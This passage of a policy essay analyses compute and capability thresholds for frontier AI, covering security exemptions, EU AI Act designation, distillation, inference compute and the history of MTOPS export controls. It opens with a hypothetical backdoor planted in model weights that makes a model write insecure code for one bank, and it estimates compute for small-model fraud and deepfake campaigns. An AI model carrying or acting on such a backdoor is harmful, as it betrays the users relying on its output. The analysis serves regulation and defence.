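Even with a good definition, the argument covers only copying. An attacker who can alter the weights might plant a hidden instruction that makes a model write insecure software whenever it works for a particular bank. The damage then depends on who uses the model, and a better model elsewhere does not reduce it. The RAND study excludes tampering, though it calls model integrity important. The European code includes measures against tampering, such as checking training data for signs of interference, but these belong to the same commitment, so the exemption removes them too. The developer must still comply with the AI Act itself, which requires adequate cybersecurity without mentioning open-weight models.

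The techniques and know-how a developer uses to improve its AI systems are also worth stealing. They are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across source code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways of stealing them. A company whose only finished model is exempt may be working on a much better one, and a thief who learned its methods could build a dangerous model without taking the exempt model's weights.

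A narrower exemption would deal with most of this. It could excuse a developer from the most expensive measures against copying, such as special hardware that keeps weights encrypted during use, but still require protections against tampering. Passwords, software updates and checks on staff protect everything on the company's network, so exempting one model from them would save little.

### How quickly the exemption widens

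The exemption covers more models as open-weight models improve. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the leading closed ones. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the lag was four to seven months on cyber tasks.

A leading developer might release a better model every two months and keep the old ones in service. If open-weight models are a year behind, about six of the developer's models are ahead of them at any time and need full protection under the code. If the lag shrinks to four months, only about two do. The exemption can widen in this way without any change to the law or the code, and it would stop widening if companies stopped publishing the weights of strong models.

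The two estimates also show why the definition of "inferior" matters. If open-weight models match a closed model's general ability after four months but its hacking ability only after seven, then for three months the closed model looks exempt by the general measure but is still worth stealing for a cyberattack.

Even with a four-month lag, a developer needs good security for more than four months. The weights exist before the model's release, sometimes long before, and a company can't build defences against a state in the week it finishes training. A developer that expects to stay at the frontier will always have at least one model to protect, so the exemption mainly reduces its spending on older models. The exemption helps companies further behind much more, because their best model may be exempt from the day they finish it.

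### How test results lead to security duties

Several leading AI companies have written their own rules that tie safeguards to a model's tested capabilities. Each company decides in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and which safeguards each one requires. If testing shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the company must have the required safeguards in place before it continues. OpenAI's framework, for example, rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to carrying out large-scale attacks, such as by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

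The European code makes this method part of a signatory's safety framework. According to Samwald and colleagues, the framework has to define tiers of risk, describe the security measures each one needs, and estimate when the company's models will reach the next tier. Companies need the estimate because defences take time to build. If stronger security takes 12 months to install and a company expects its model to have a dangerous capability in eight months, it has to start at once and may have to delay the model.

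A company that writes its own thresholds can also remove them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic acknowledged that an AI able to automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but put off deciding the threshold and safeguards. In version 3.0, published in February 2026, it dropped the category without having set either. Anthropic still tested its models' hacking skills, but no test result alone would commit it to new safeguards.

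Anthropic's Mythos model, reportedly skilled at finding software vulnerabilities, appeared the same year. The company could still guard such a model closely by choice, or because it crossed a threshold in another field. But outsiders could no longer check whether Anthropic had kept a promise about cyber capabilities. The European code leaves its signatories less freedom here, because it requires all of them to assess the risk of cyberattacks.

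### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Companies and regulators could also set a risk threshold, which gives the likelihood and severity of harm they will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares this approach with compute and capability thresholds. In US aviation, for instance, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it is above 1 in 10,000 per plant, and broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million.

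Koessler and colleagues give each kind of threshold a different job:

- Compute thresholds pick out models that need closer examination and some precautions.
- Capability thresholds determine when a developer must add safeguards before it goes ahead.
- Risk thresholds help to decide where the capability thresholds should be.

As in Koessler's work with Heim, the three researchers argue that compute should trigger scrutiny of a model but never determine whether its risk is acceptable. But they give security as an example of a precaution that compute can justify. Early security makes sense because a thief could copy a model's weights before anyone has finished testing it.

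Under SAFE-AI's three tiers, compute alone determines how much protection a model needs for as long as it exists. A version closer to Koessler and colleagues' argument would use compute to assign tiers only until test results arrive, then move models up or down based on those results. Developers could gain by testing badly, so an outside body should confirm any result that lowers a model's protection.

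Setting a capability threshold from a risk threshold takes three steps. The regulator first chooses an acceptable risk, then works out how a model could lead to the harm, and finally finds the capability at which the risk becomes too high. Suppose that it accepts an additional yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of a biological attack that kills more than 50 people. If 100 people a year would seriously attempt such an attack with the model's help, the model may raise each one's chance of success by at most 1 in a million:

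100 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/10,000

If good security and controls on users allow only one of the 100 to get the model, the acceptable increase rises to 1 in 10,000. A developer that protects the weights can therefore keep a more capable model at the same level of risk.

The example also shows why Koessler and colleagues don't yet want decisions to rest on risk estimates alone. An experiment with a few dozen volunteers can't detect a difference of 1 in 10,000, let alone 1 in a million, and nobody knows how many people would attempt the attack. A company that wants to release a model could also choose guesses that favour release. Koessler and colleagues still see value in setting the acceptable risk beforehand, because it is harder to call a risk tolerable if it exceeds a published limit. They also criticise companies for asking mainly whether a capability could cause a disaster rather than how likely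 that is, which can make thresholds too strict.

### Comparing thresholds by expected harm

Anterola and colleagues apply this approach to the companies' existing thresholds. They argue that the differences between companies put pressure on the stricter ones to relax their rules, and propose a common minimum that any company could exceed. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on whether the model would add expected harm on a severe scale. The same model could cross the first without crossing the second. To compare them, the proposal converts both into expected harm per year. For each type of attack,

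expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that one succeeds and h is the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with the model and without it, added up over all types of attack.

Suppose that criminals attempt a certain fraud a million times a year, that 1% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected harm is $500 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 1.2 million and the success rate to 1.5%, the expected harm rises to $900 million, so the model adds $400 million a year.

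For attacks with several stages, P is the product of the chances of completing each stage, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. A model with an 80% chance at each of five stages completes the whole attack 33% of the time. At 90% per stage, it does so 59% of the time. A modest improvement in a model's test score for each stage can therefore nearly double the expected harm, which is a reason not to set thresholds in proportion to test scores.

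The proposal then multiplies the added harm by a number for how widely the model is available. A model that anyone can use online counts as 1, one restricted to trusted customers counts as less, and an open-weight model can count as more than 1, because users can remove its safeguards. Anterola and colleagues use this to compare ways of releasing a model, but it can also put a value on security. Suppose that trusted access has a value of 0.1 and open weights a value of 3. The model in the example then adds $40 million of harm a year while its developer restricts it, and $1.2 billion if a thief publishes the weights. Security that cuts the yearly chance of such a theft from 10% to 2% prevents an expected

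0.08 × ($1.2 billion − $40 million) ≈ $93 million

of harm in the first year after a theft, and a regulator could compare that with what the security costs.

The weakness is in the inputs. Anterola and colleagues describe their attack numbers, success rates and values for availability as their own illustrative assumptions. Even the total harm from cybercrime is uncertain. They use an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. If a model increased cybercrime by a fifth, a $10 billion threshold would cover it under their estimate, which implies $100 billion of added harm, but exempt it under the FBI figure, which implies $3.3 billion.

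If companies used a common formula, an auditor could at least see which assumption two of them disagree about and ask each to defend its number. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. For AI that automates AI research, they dropped expected harm as the measure because such AI has no single path to damage. They instead based the threshold on whether a model speeds up AI progress beyond its earlier trend.

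## Dealing with dangerous models below the threshold

A model below a compute threshold can still be dangerous for any of four reasons. It may specialise in a subject such as biology, it may have learned from a larger model, its user may let it compute for a long time on each task, or the intended harm may need so little skill that even a weak model is enough. Each case needs a different remedy, and rules about training cannot cover some of these models.

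### Specialised models

Most of a general chatbot's training covers languages, facts and skills that are no use for making a pathogen. A protein model trains on one kind of data, so it can become good at its subject with far less computation. By the usual rule of thumb, a protein model with 10 billion parameters takes 3 × 10^22 operations to train on 500 billion tokens. That is about a three-hundredth of the European threshold for systemic risk, and less than a third of the separate threshold for biological models in the 2023 US executive order.

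To set a low threshold for biology, legislators have to know in advance which subjects are dangerous. A threshold low enough to cover the model in this example would also cover many university laboratories that design vaccines, so the duties would have to be light, such as registering the model and controlling who can copy it. A condition about the training data might work better than a lower threshold. A model trained on viruses that infect people deserves attention at almost any size, while one that designs enzymes for washing powder probably doesn't.

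The EU has no separate threshold for such models, and its rules may not apply to them, because the rules cover only general-purpose models. The European Commission (2025) gives examples of models trained with 10^24 operations that are too narrow to count, such as ones that play chess, predict the weather or transcribe speech. By the same reasoning, the rules would not cover a model that can only design proteins, however much compute its developer used. They still cover a general-purpose model with extra training in biology, but the company that added the training takes on duties only in cases that the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as exceptional.

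### Models that learned from larger ones

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that distillation separates a model's capability from the original training run, because a small "student" model gains abilities from a larger "teacher".

Suppose that a teacher took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and has 100 billion active parameters. It writes 5 trillion tokens, from which a student with 8 billion parameters learns. The computation is then

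- writing the tokens: 2 × (100 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 10^24
- training the student: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^23.

The European Commission generally counts both toward the student's total, which comes to about an eighth of the 10^25 threshold. It also counts the compute used to generate outputs that the developer discards. If the teacher generated ten times as much and the developer kept only the best tenth, the total would be just over 10^25. But the guidelines leave out the 5 × 10^25 operations used to train the teacher, even though that training is the main source of the student's abilities.

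Counting the teacher's training compute would bring all of its students above the threshold, even one that only sorts a shop's emails. A more selective clause could apply only when the teacher is above the threshold. The student's developer would then have to compare the two models on tests of dangerous capabilities, and would take on the full duties only if the student came close to the teacher's results. The developer would need to know the teacher's status, and the AI Act already requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

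The guidelines may treat a company's own small models more strictly. Everything a provider does to a model after its main training run counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where a model ends. If a company distils its own covered model, the small version might therefore be covered too. A model that another company distilled from the same original would more clearly be a new model.

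### Computation at the time of use

A trained model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts at a problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, uses hypothetical figures to suggest that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that uses these methods.

The benefits of extra computation are limited. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that many techniques reach a plateau, so someone who ran a model of GPT-4's level with 100,000 times the usual computation might not benefit from most of it. Getting past a plateau takes skilled researchers. But according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, once they know how to train a model to use longer reasoning, the training can be cheap.

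One proposed remedy is a second, lower threshold, such as 10^24 operations, for models trained to benefit from extra computation. This category was narrow when reasoning models were new, but leading developers now routinely train models to reason, so adding the second threshold would be close to lowering the threshold for everyone.

Another option is to count the computation that a model uses after release. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies could report when a model's use passes a set amount. But total use measures a model's popularity, and an attacker may need comparatively little computation. A model with 50 billion active parameters needs about 10^11 operations to write a token. If 100 million people each have it write 10,000 tokens a day, they use 10^25 operations in 100 days. An attacker who has it make 1,000 attempts at a problem, at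 100,000 tokens each, uses only 10^19.

Counting each customer separately is better, but an office of 1,000 people who each use 100,000 tokens a day uses as much computation in a day as this attacker does in total. To tell the two apart, the cloud company has to know something about what its customers are doing, which *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* concedes is more intrusive than watching for large training runs. Volume is a better guide to large-scale copying, because the 5 trillion tokens in the distillation example are 50,000 times what the attacker used.

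Ansari compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary arrangements, and found that none of them imposes duties based on the computation used to run a model. That is true of what triggers the rules, but once the EU's Act covers a model, its provider must assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life, including while customers use it. The gap therefore concerns models that never crossed the training threshold.

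Ansari then rated 20 possible mechanisms for governing use:

- For 15 of them, at least one large provider already sells or uses the underlying technology. They include counting the tokens in each request, identifying account holders, limiting how fast a customer can send requests, filtering outputs and shutting down a deployment.
- Two could be ready within two or three years. One would run the model in a protected part of the hardware that can prove which model produced an answer.
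- Two need perhaps five to ten years of research, including mathematical proofs that a provider ran the stated computation.
- Measuring the energy used by each request, as a tool of regulation, remains speculative.

These ratings describe whether the technology exists, and Ansari warns that most of it works only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. No mechanism was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven and agreed on five.

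The cheapest rule would require companies that host powerful models to verify large customers and keep records of their use. These companies already count tokens to bill customers, so the extra cost should be modest. The rule would not cover someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

### Harms that need little capability

Some attacks need only fluent text, a plausible picture or a familiar voice. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, a position paper by a RAND researcher, estimated how much computation such campaigns would take with models of less than 30 billion parameters. Puri started from four real cases and varied their size:

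| Campaign | Simulated scale |
|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails to employees, based on a 2015 case in which the company Ubiquiti lost over $46 million | 2,500 to 25,000 messages in 15 to 30 days |
| Automated social media accounts, based on a campaign about Brexit | 50,000 to 100,000 posts in 15 to 30 days |
| Fake nude images for blackmail, based on the DeepNude app | 75,000 to 150,000 images in 50 to 100 days |
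| Telephone fraud with a cloned voice | A spoken reply within one or two seconds |

Puri broke each campaign into tasks, such as writing a post or making an image, and measured the computation for each task by running small models on an Nvidia V100, a chip from 2017. Repeated simulations with different message lengths, image sizes and model sizes gave a range for each campaign. Puri then multiplied the top of each range by ten to allow for work the simulations left out, such as researching a victim, and divided the bottom by ten to allow for more efficient software.

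A single V100 or an Apple desktop chip could handle much of the estimated range for each campaign. Ten V100s, which Puri says cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would exceed the highest estimate for every campaign. There is also some evidence that small models are good enough. Puri cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and another in which people recognised fake faces only about 60% of the time. But Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that such models could carry out entire campaigns.

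Puri next asked whether governments could simply lower their limits on computation, and estimated what five ordinary jobs require:

| Ordinary job | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training a system that recommends products or advertisements | 10^18 to 10^19 |
| Predicting the structure of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of autonomous driving | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Checking a day's email for fraud in a company of 1,000 people | 10^14 to 10^15 |
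| Transcribing a day's calls in a call centre with 20 staff | 10^13 to 10^14 |

According to Puri, each of these jobs needs more computation than any of the campaigns, so a limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would disrupt a lot of legitimate research and business. The claim seems too strong for the two smallest jobs, the email check and the call centre. Assuming two operations per parameter per token, writing 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each with models of 2 to 30 billion parameters takes between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 operations, which is more than either job needs. The conclusion still holds, because a limit low enough to stop the posts would also stop the protein research and the recommendation system.

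All of these figures except the one for the recommendation system measure the computation needed to run models, so they are more relevant to restrictions on chips than to training thresholds. But a training threshold would have the same problem. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^22 operations, about the scale of a student project. A threshold low enough to cover that model would also come too late for the thousands of small models that anyone can already download.

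Guarding the weights of such models would not help either, and not all the campaigns depend on AI. The fraud against Ubiquiti, for example, took place years before today's language models existed. The models change the cost of such campaigns, and perhaps their quality.

General law is therefore a better remedy for these harms. Fraud and blackmail are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses, and product law can make a company pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if the model in it was trained with very little compute. Both mostly apply after the harm is done, and prosecutors have to find the criminal, who may be abroad. These limits are tolerable for most frauds but not for an attack that could kill thousands of people, because no later punishment or compensation would be adequate.

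Other defences can protect potential victims or restrict what else an attacker needs. A company that phones a known number before transferring money can stop a false request, whether a person or a model wrote it. Puri recommends better detection of fake media and stronger safeguards around the materials for dangerous attacks, since someone with a computer-generated design for a virus still needs a laboratory to make it. Those safeguards would also help against specialised biological models that fall below every compute threshold.

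### Designation under the EU's AI Act

The European Commission can add an individual model to the systemic-risk category even if it took fewer than 10^25 operations to train. According to the Commission's *Article 51* page, the model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, which has 60 experts according to Arab 48.

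Annex XIII to the Act lists what the Commission has to consider:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example
- the results of capability tests, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- the number of business users and other registered users.

These criteria cover much of what a compute threshold misses. Test results can reveal a capable student model, and access to tools can show that a modest model is able to act on its own. The annex doesn't specify the weight of each criterion, which lets the Commission deal with unexpected cases but makes its decisions hard for developers to predict.

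The comparison with the most advanced models is a bigger weakness. A small model might be mediocre at everything except finding flaws in software, where it is dangerous. Its overall capabilities would not be equivalent to those of a leading model, so the Commission would have to rely on its impact, which the provider could dispute. For a security rule, a better test would be whether the model can give serious help with a specified harm.

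Designation may also come too late. The provider's duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision, and by then the weights may have been on a poorly protected server for months. If the provider has already published them, it can be required to assess the risks and report incidents, but it cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.

Someone also has to notice the model. The leaderboard Puri used for data on model sizes listed more than 5,000 open models, or more than 80 for each of the 60 experts to examine. It would help the Commission decide where to look if developers sent it a short notice, with results from a few standard tests, for every model trained with more than 10^24 operations. These notices wouldn't cover the smallest models, so officials could run cheap automated tests on the most downloaded of those.

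The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold so far. The title of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) suggests that it has little experience enforcing these rules in general. The Commission can also use this power to designate a model above the threshold whose provider failed to report it. In that case, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine.

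A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation under Annex XIII after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

### When a provider argues that its model is not dangerous

The AI Act also lets a provider contest the presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that its model will cross it. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider may argue in the same notification that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk.

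The provider has to supply the evidence. The European Commission expects actual or forecast test results, and strongly advises providers to add details of the model's design, training data and methods. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider at 1.1 × 10^25 operations has an easier case to make than one at 10^26. Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision and hear its reply.

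Two features of this procedure help protect the public. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments, so it can't suspend those duties by making an unfounded claim. The provider also can't cite its safeguards as evidence that the model presents no risk, just as a chemical plant couldn't lower its risk tier by putting up a fence.

The standard for rebuttal has the same weakness as the one for designation. A provider can succeed by showing that its model is not among the most advanced at the time of notification, a standard that rises as other companies improve their models. Suppose the best model of 2025 could give an amateur serious help with a weapon. A new model that matched it in 2027 could give the same help, but its provider could argue that it was not advanced enough to count. If no open-weight model offered that help, the new model's weights would still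 be worth stealing.

The Commission should therefore ask for tests of specific dangerous capabilities before it accepts such an argument, and should be wary of forecasts made before training has finished. Waiting for real results extends the provider's duties by a few months. Wrongly accepting the argument could do much more harm, because the provider's duties under these rules, including cybersecurity, end when it learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission may reverse its decision or later designate the model, but neither reversal nor designation would recover weights stolen in the meantime.

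## Revising the threshold as technology improves

Designation corrects a threshold for one model at a time, but improvements in technology make the threshold wrong for many models at once, so the law also needs a way to change the threshold itself. The closest precedent is US export controls on powerful computers. The government raised a threshold for computing speed seven times between 1994 and 2002, and replaced the measure in 2006.

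### A threshold that rose nearly a thousandfold

The controls were meant to keep certain countries from getting computers that could help design missiles and nuclear weapons. Exporters needed a licence for any machine rated above a set number of MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. A computer rated at 2,000 MTOPS could in theory perform two billion operations per second. MTOPS measures speed, whereas training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model.

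From 1996 the rules divided countries into four tiers. Exporters could sell freely to western Europe and Japan, but practically nothing to Iran or Iraq. Most of the argument was about the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. The table is based on *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress. Figures from 1996 onwards are for the third tier.

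| Date | Licence required above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

On average, the threshold doubled every year. Ordinary computers were improving so fast that any fixed threshold soon covered them. By 2004, most new desktop machines were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 rule many office computers would have needed a licence for export to China.

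But a slower computer could still be dangerous after faster ones went on sale. According to an anecdote that McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat, engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. From 1996, a civilian buyer in China could get a machine seven times as fast without a licence.

### Between what cannot be controlled and what dangerous uses need

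The 1996 reform followed a study that the commerce and defence departments had commissioned from Stanford University. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, argued that the controls made sense only under three conditions:

- Some problems of great importance to national security need a powerful computer.
- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on those problems.
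- The computers have features that make effective control possible.

They derived a lower and an upper bound for the threshold from these conditions. The lower bound is the speed below which the government cannot stop computers from spreading, because manufacturers make too many of them and sell them through too many channels. The upper bound is the lowest speed above that level that a dangerous use requires. A threshold can work only if there is room for it between the bounds, because one below the lower bound burdens exporters without stopping anyone, and one above the upper bound releases machines that the government could have kept back.

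In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found one group of military research uses starting at about 7,000 and a group of battlefield uses, such as defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000. A threshold of 6,000 would therefore have passed the test. But they expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. Controls would then stop covering the first group of uses within about two years and the second a few years later. Any later threshold would have to be justified by more demanding uses, and they suspected that few would be left.

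The follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, similarly concluded in 1998 that controls were still viable but much weaker, because few uses strongly met all three conditions.

Goodman and colleagues wanted the government to recalculate both bounds at least once a year, using a method that others could repeat. They wrote that officials had tended to put off reviews until industry pressure became intense.

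### What auditors found

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that the system was ineffective. The threshold was then 28,000 MTOPS, but engineers had already linked freely available machines into clusters that reached about 70,000. Each machine was below the threshold, so none needed a licence. The grid standards have a similar gap, because several small power stations can add up to a large one. GAO may have overstated the gap in export controls, because clusters were harder to operate than to build, and a defence department analysis in 2001 concluded that a cluster was not equivalent to a single powerful computer.

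MTOPS was also becoming a less reliable measure of performance. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly data moved between the parts of a computer. Experts who met in 1997 had found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two, and they expected the differences to grow.

According to GAO, officials chose 28,000 MTOPS because they expected machines rated at 26,000 to be widely available in early 2001. Congress had required the president to report on every significant military use of computers at the new level, but the report mentioned only 22 of 172 known uses. In the Stanford study's terms, officials had estimated the lower bound but largely ignored the upper one.

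The next estimate of the lower bound was wrong too. To justify raising the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS, the White House predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and listed ten companies that it expected to make them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that only one of the ten was making such a server by May. Officials had relied on information from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase. GAO added that countries of concern had found it difficult to build computers this powerful themselves, so the government had released machines that it could probably still have controlled.

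In February 2006, more than five years after GAO had called MTOPS outdated, the government replaced it with Adjusted Peak Performance. This measure gives extra weight to vector processors, which are used in specialised supercomputers, and so better distinguishes those supercomputers from mass-market machines. The new threshold was 0.75 weighted teraflops, or 0.75 trillion operations per second after the weighting.

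Officials still had to choose a threshold under the new measure. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found no record of why they had chosen 0.75 over the alternatives. Since 2002 they had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions, and 28 of them would no longer need a licence. The defence department replied that it was impractical to assess every military use because the technology changed so fast, and that many exported computers were becoming obsolete. GAO answered that a computer too old for the US government might still be useful to another country's military. The same is true of an AI model that its developer has replaced with a better one.

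### When a proxy stops tracking its purpose

The Institute for Law & AI cites the MTOPS rules as an example of governance misspecification, which occurs when a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The proxy may be a poor fit from the start, or it may become one as technology changes.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is a clear case of the second kind. Congress wanted to let people copy music at home while compensating the music industry, so it added a royalty to the price of digital recorders. It expected digital tape to become the standard, and wrote a definition that left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. The Rio, an early portable MP3 player that took its music from a hard drive, made the law obsolete in less than six years. An appeals court ruled that the Act did not cover the player, while acknowledging that the ruling would "effectively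 eviscerate the Act".

Congress could not have saved that law by changing the royalty rate, because the definition no longer described how people copied music. AI regulators also need to distinguish an outdated number from a failing measure. If dangerous capabilities still appear mainly in models trained with more compute, but take less compute to reach than before, a lower threshold will help. If models trained with little compute become dangerous about as often as those trained with a lot, no compute threshold will separate dangerous models from safe ones, and the regulator needs another measure.

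### A fixed number covers more models each year

As companies spend more on computation, more of their models exceed any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, estimates how quickly this will happen. Kumar and Manning, who made it, used records of 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023 and proceeded in four steps:

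1. They projected the world's total AI computation. Past data suggested growth of 6.3 times a year and a detailed forecast suggested 3.4, so they gave the second figure three times the weight and arrived at about 4.1.
2. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the next two years.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the past, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest had taken about 90% of it, and those in the next factor of ten about 9%.
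4. They assumed that the largest model takes between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute, and drew models at random until each size group had used up its share.

Suppose that training compute for a year totals 10^27 operations and the largest model uses a fifth of that, or 2 × 10^26. Suppose also that the models within a factor of ten of the largest, counting the largest itself, use 9 × 10^26 in total. If they average 6 × 10^25 each, there are 15 of them.

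Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives the median number of models above each threshold by the end of the year, with the 90% range in brackets.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

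The count in the first row grows by 32 models in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. If the EU kept its threshold and the same number of staff, officials would have less time for each model every year.

A threshold set relative to the largest training run covers a much steadier number of new models each year. If it is set at a tenth of the largest run so far, the median is 14 to 16 new models in each year from 2025 to 2028. In the worked example, if the year's total and the size of every model both grow fourfold, there is still room for 15 models.

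Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020–2023, and the actual counts all fell within the 90% ranges. This check provides limited support because the method was built with data from those same years and some of the ranges are wide. For 2023, the range for models above 10^23 operations was 36 to 128, and the actual count was 54.

The forecast can be partly checked against a later count by CSIS, which found three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026. That is the bottom of the forecast range for the end of 2025, and the range for the end of 2026 starts at 12. Companies may have trained more such models without publishing their compute. But the forecast may also be too high, because it assumes that developers will divide their compute among models much as they did before 2024. The database could also cause errors in either direction, because it leaves out less notable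 models and includes some that may never reach the European or American market.

### The same capability takes less compute

Algorithmic efficiency works in the opposite direction, because a capability that once needed a model above the threshold can later appear in one below it. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the time until a capability needs only a tenth of the compute is

t = ln 10 / ln g

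The next table shows when a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take only 10^25, the difference between the American and European thresholds.

| Assumed efficiency gain per year | Years until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 |
| 6 times | 1.3 |
| 16 times | 0.8 |
| 60 times | 0.6 |

The lowest rate has the best support. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the cost of training a simple model to classify images with 93% accuracy fell 200-fold, from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. If the price of computation halved every two years, cheaper hardware would explain a factor of four, and better methods would explain the remaining factor of 50, or about 2.7-fold a year. For language models, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Its 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14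 months corresponds to a reduction of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year.

A rate of 6 is slightly above that interval. The comparison of Llama 3 8B with Falcon 180B suggests a similar rate, but Falcon may have been unusually inefficient. The rates of 16 and 60 are far above both estimates and are best used to test how well a threshold would work if progress were much faster.

Even a precise average might not apply to the capabilities that matter for security, because both estimates concern general performance. The compute needed to find software flaws or help develop a pathogen may fall faster or more slowly. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, can also cause a sudden drop once the larger model is available. Yearly tests to find the smallest dangerous model would give a more relevant rate of decline.

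The growing number of models is a reason to raise the threshold, and improving efficiency is a reason to lower it. Under the Stanford test, this conflict can leave no workable threshold. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations and officials cannot keep track of projects smaller than 10^25, which cost about $7 million in 2024. The threshold must then lie between those two numbers. The upper bound falls as efficiency improves, and the lower bound rises as $7 million buys more computation. If efficiency triples each year and computation per dollar doubles every two years, the bounds meet after about 1.6 years, or after about nine months if efficiency improves 16-fold a year. After that, any compute threshold would either miss dangerous models or cover more projects than officials can follow.

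### Ways to revise a threshold

Legislators can revise a threshold by passing a new law, or they can write a process for revising it into the original law. By December 2026, no AI law's compute threshold had changed by either method.

| Method | Who changes the number | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act (EU) | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | None; the threshold is still 10^25 |
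| Periodic review (California) | The legislature, after yearly advice from the state's technology department | None; the first advice is due by 1 January 2027 |
| Relative threshold | Nobody; it follows the largest training run | No compute threshold in force works this way |
| Agency discretion | A government department or agency | Used for chip export controls, not for training compute |
| Expiry date | The legislature, when it renews the law | No AI threshold has ended this way; the chemical security programme did |

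The European method is the most flexible of those now in law. The Commission can move the threshold in either direction, and the AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object. If efficiency triples each year, reaching a given capability takes about a quarter less compute after three months, so the delay does little harm. Gathering evidence for a new threshold is likely to take longer.

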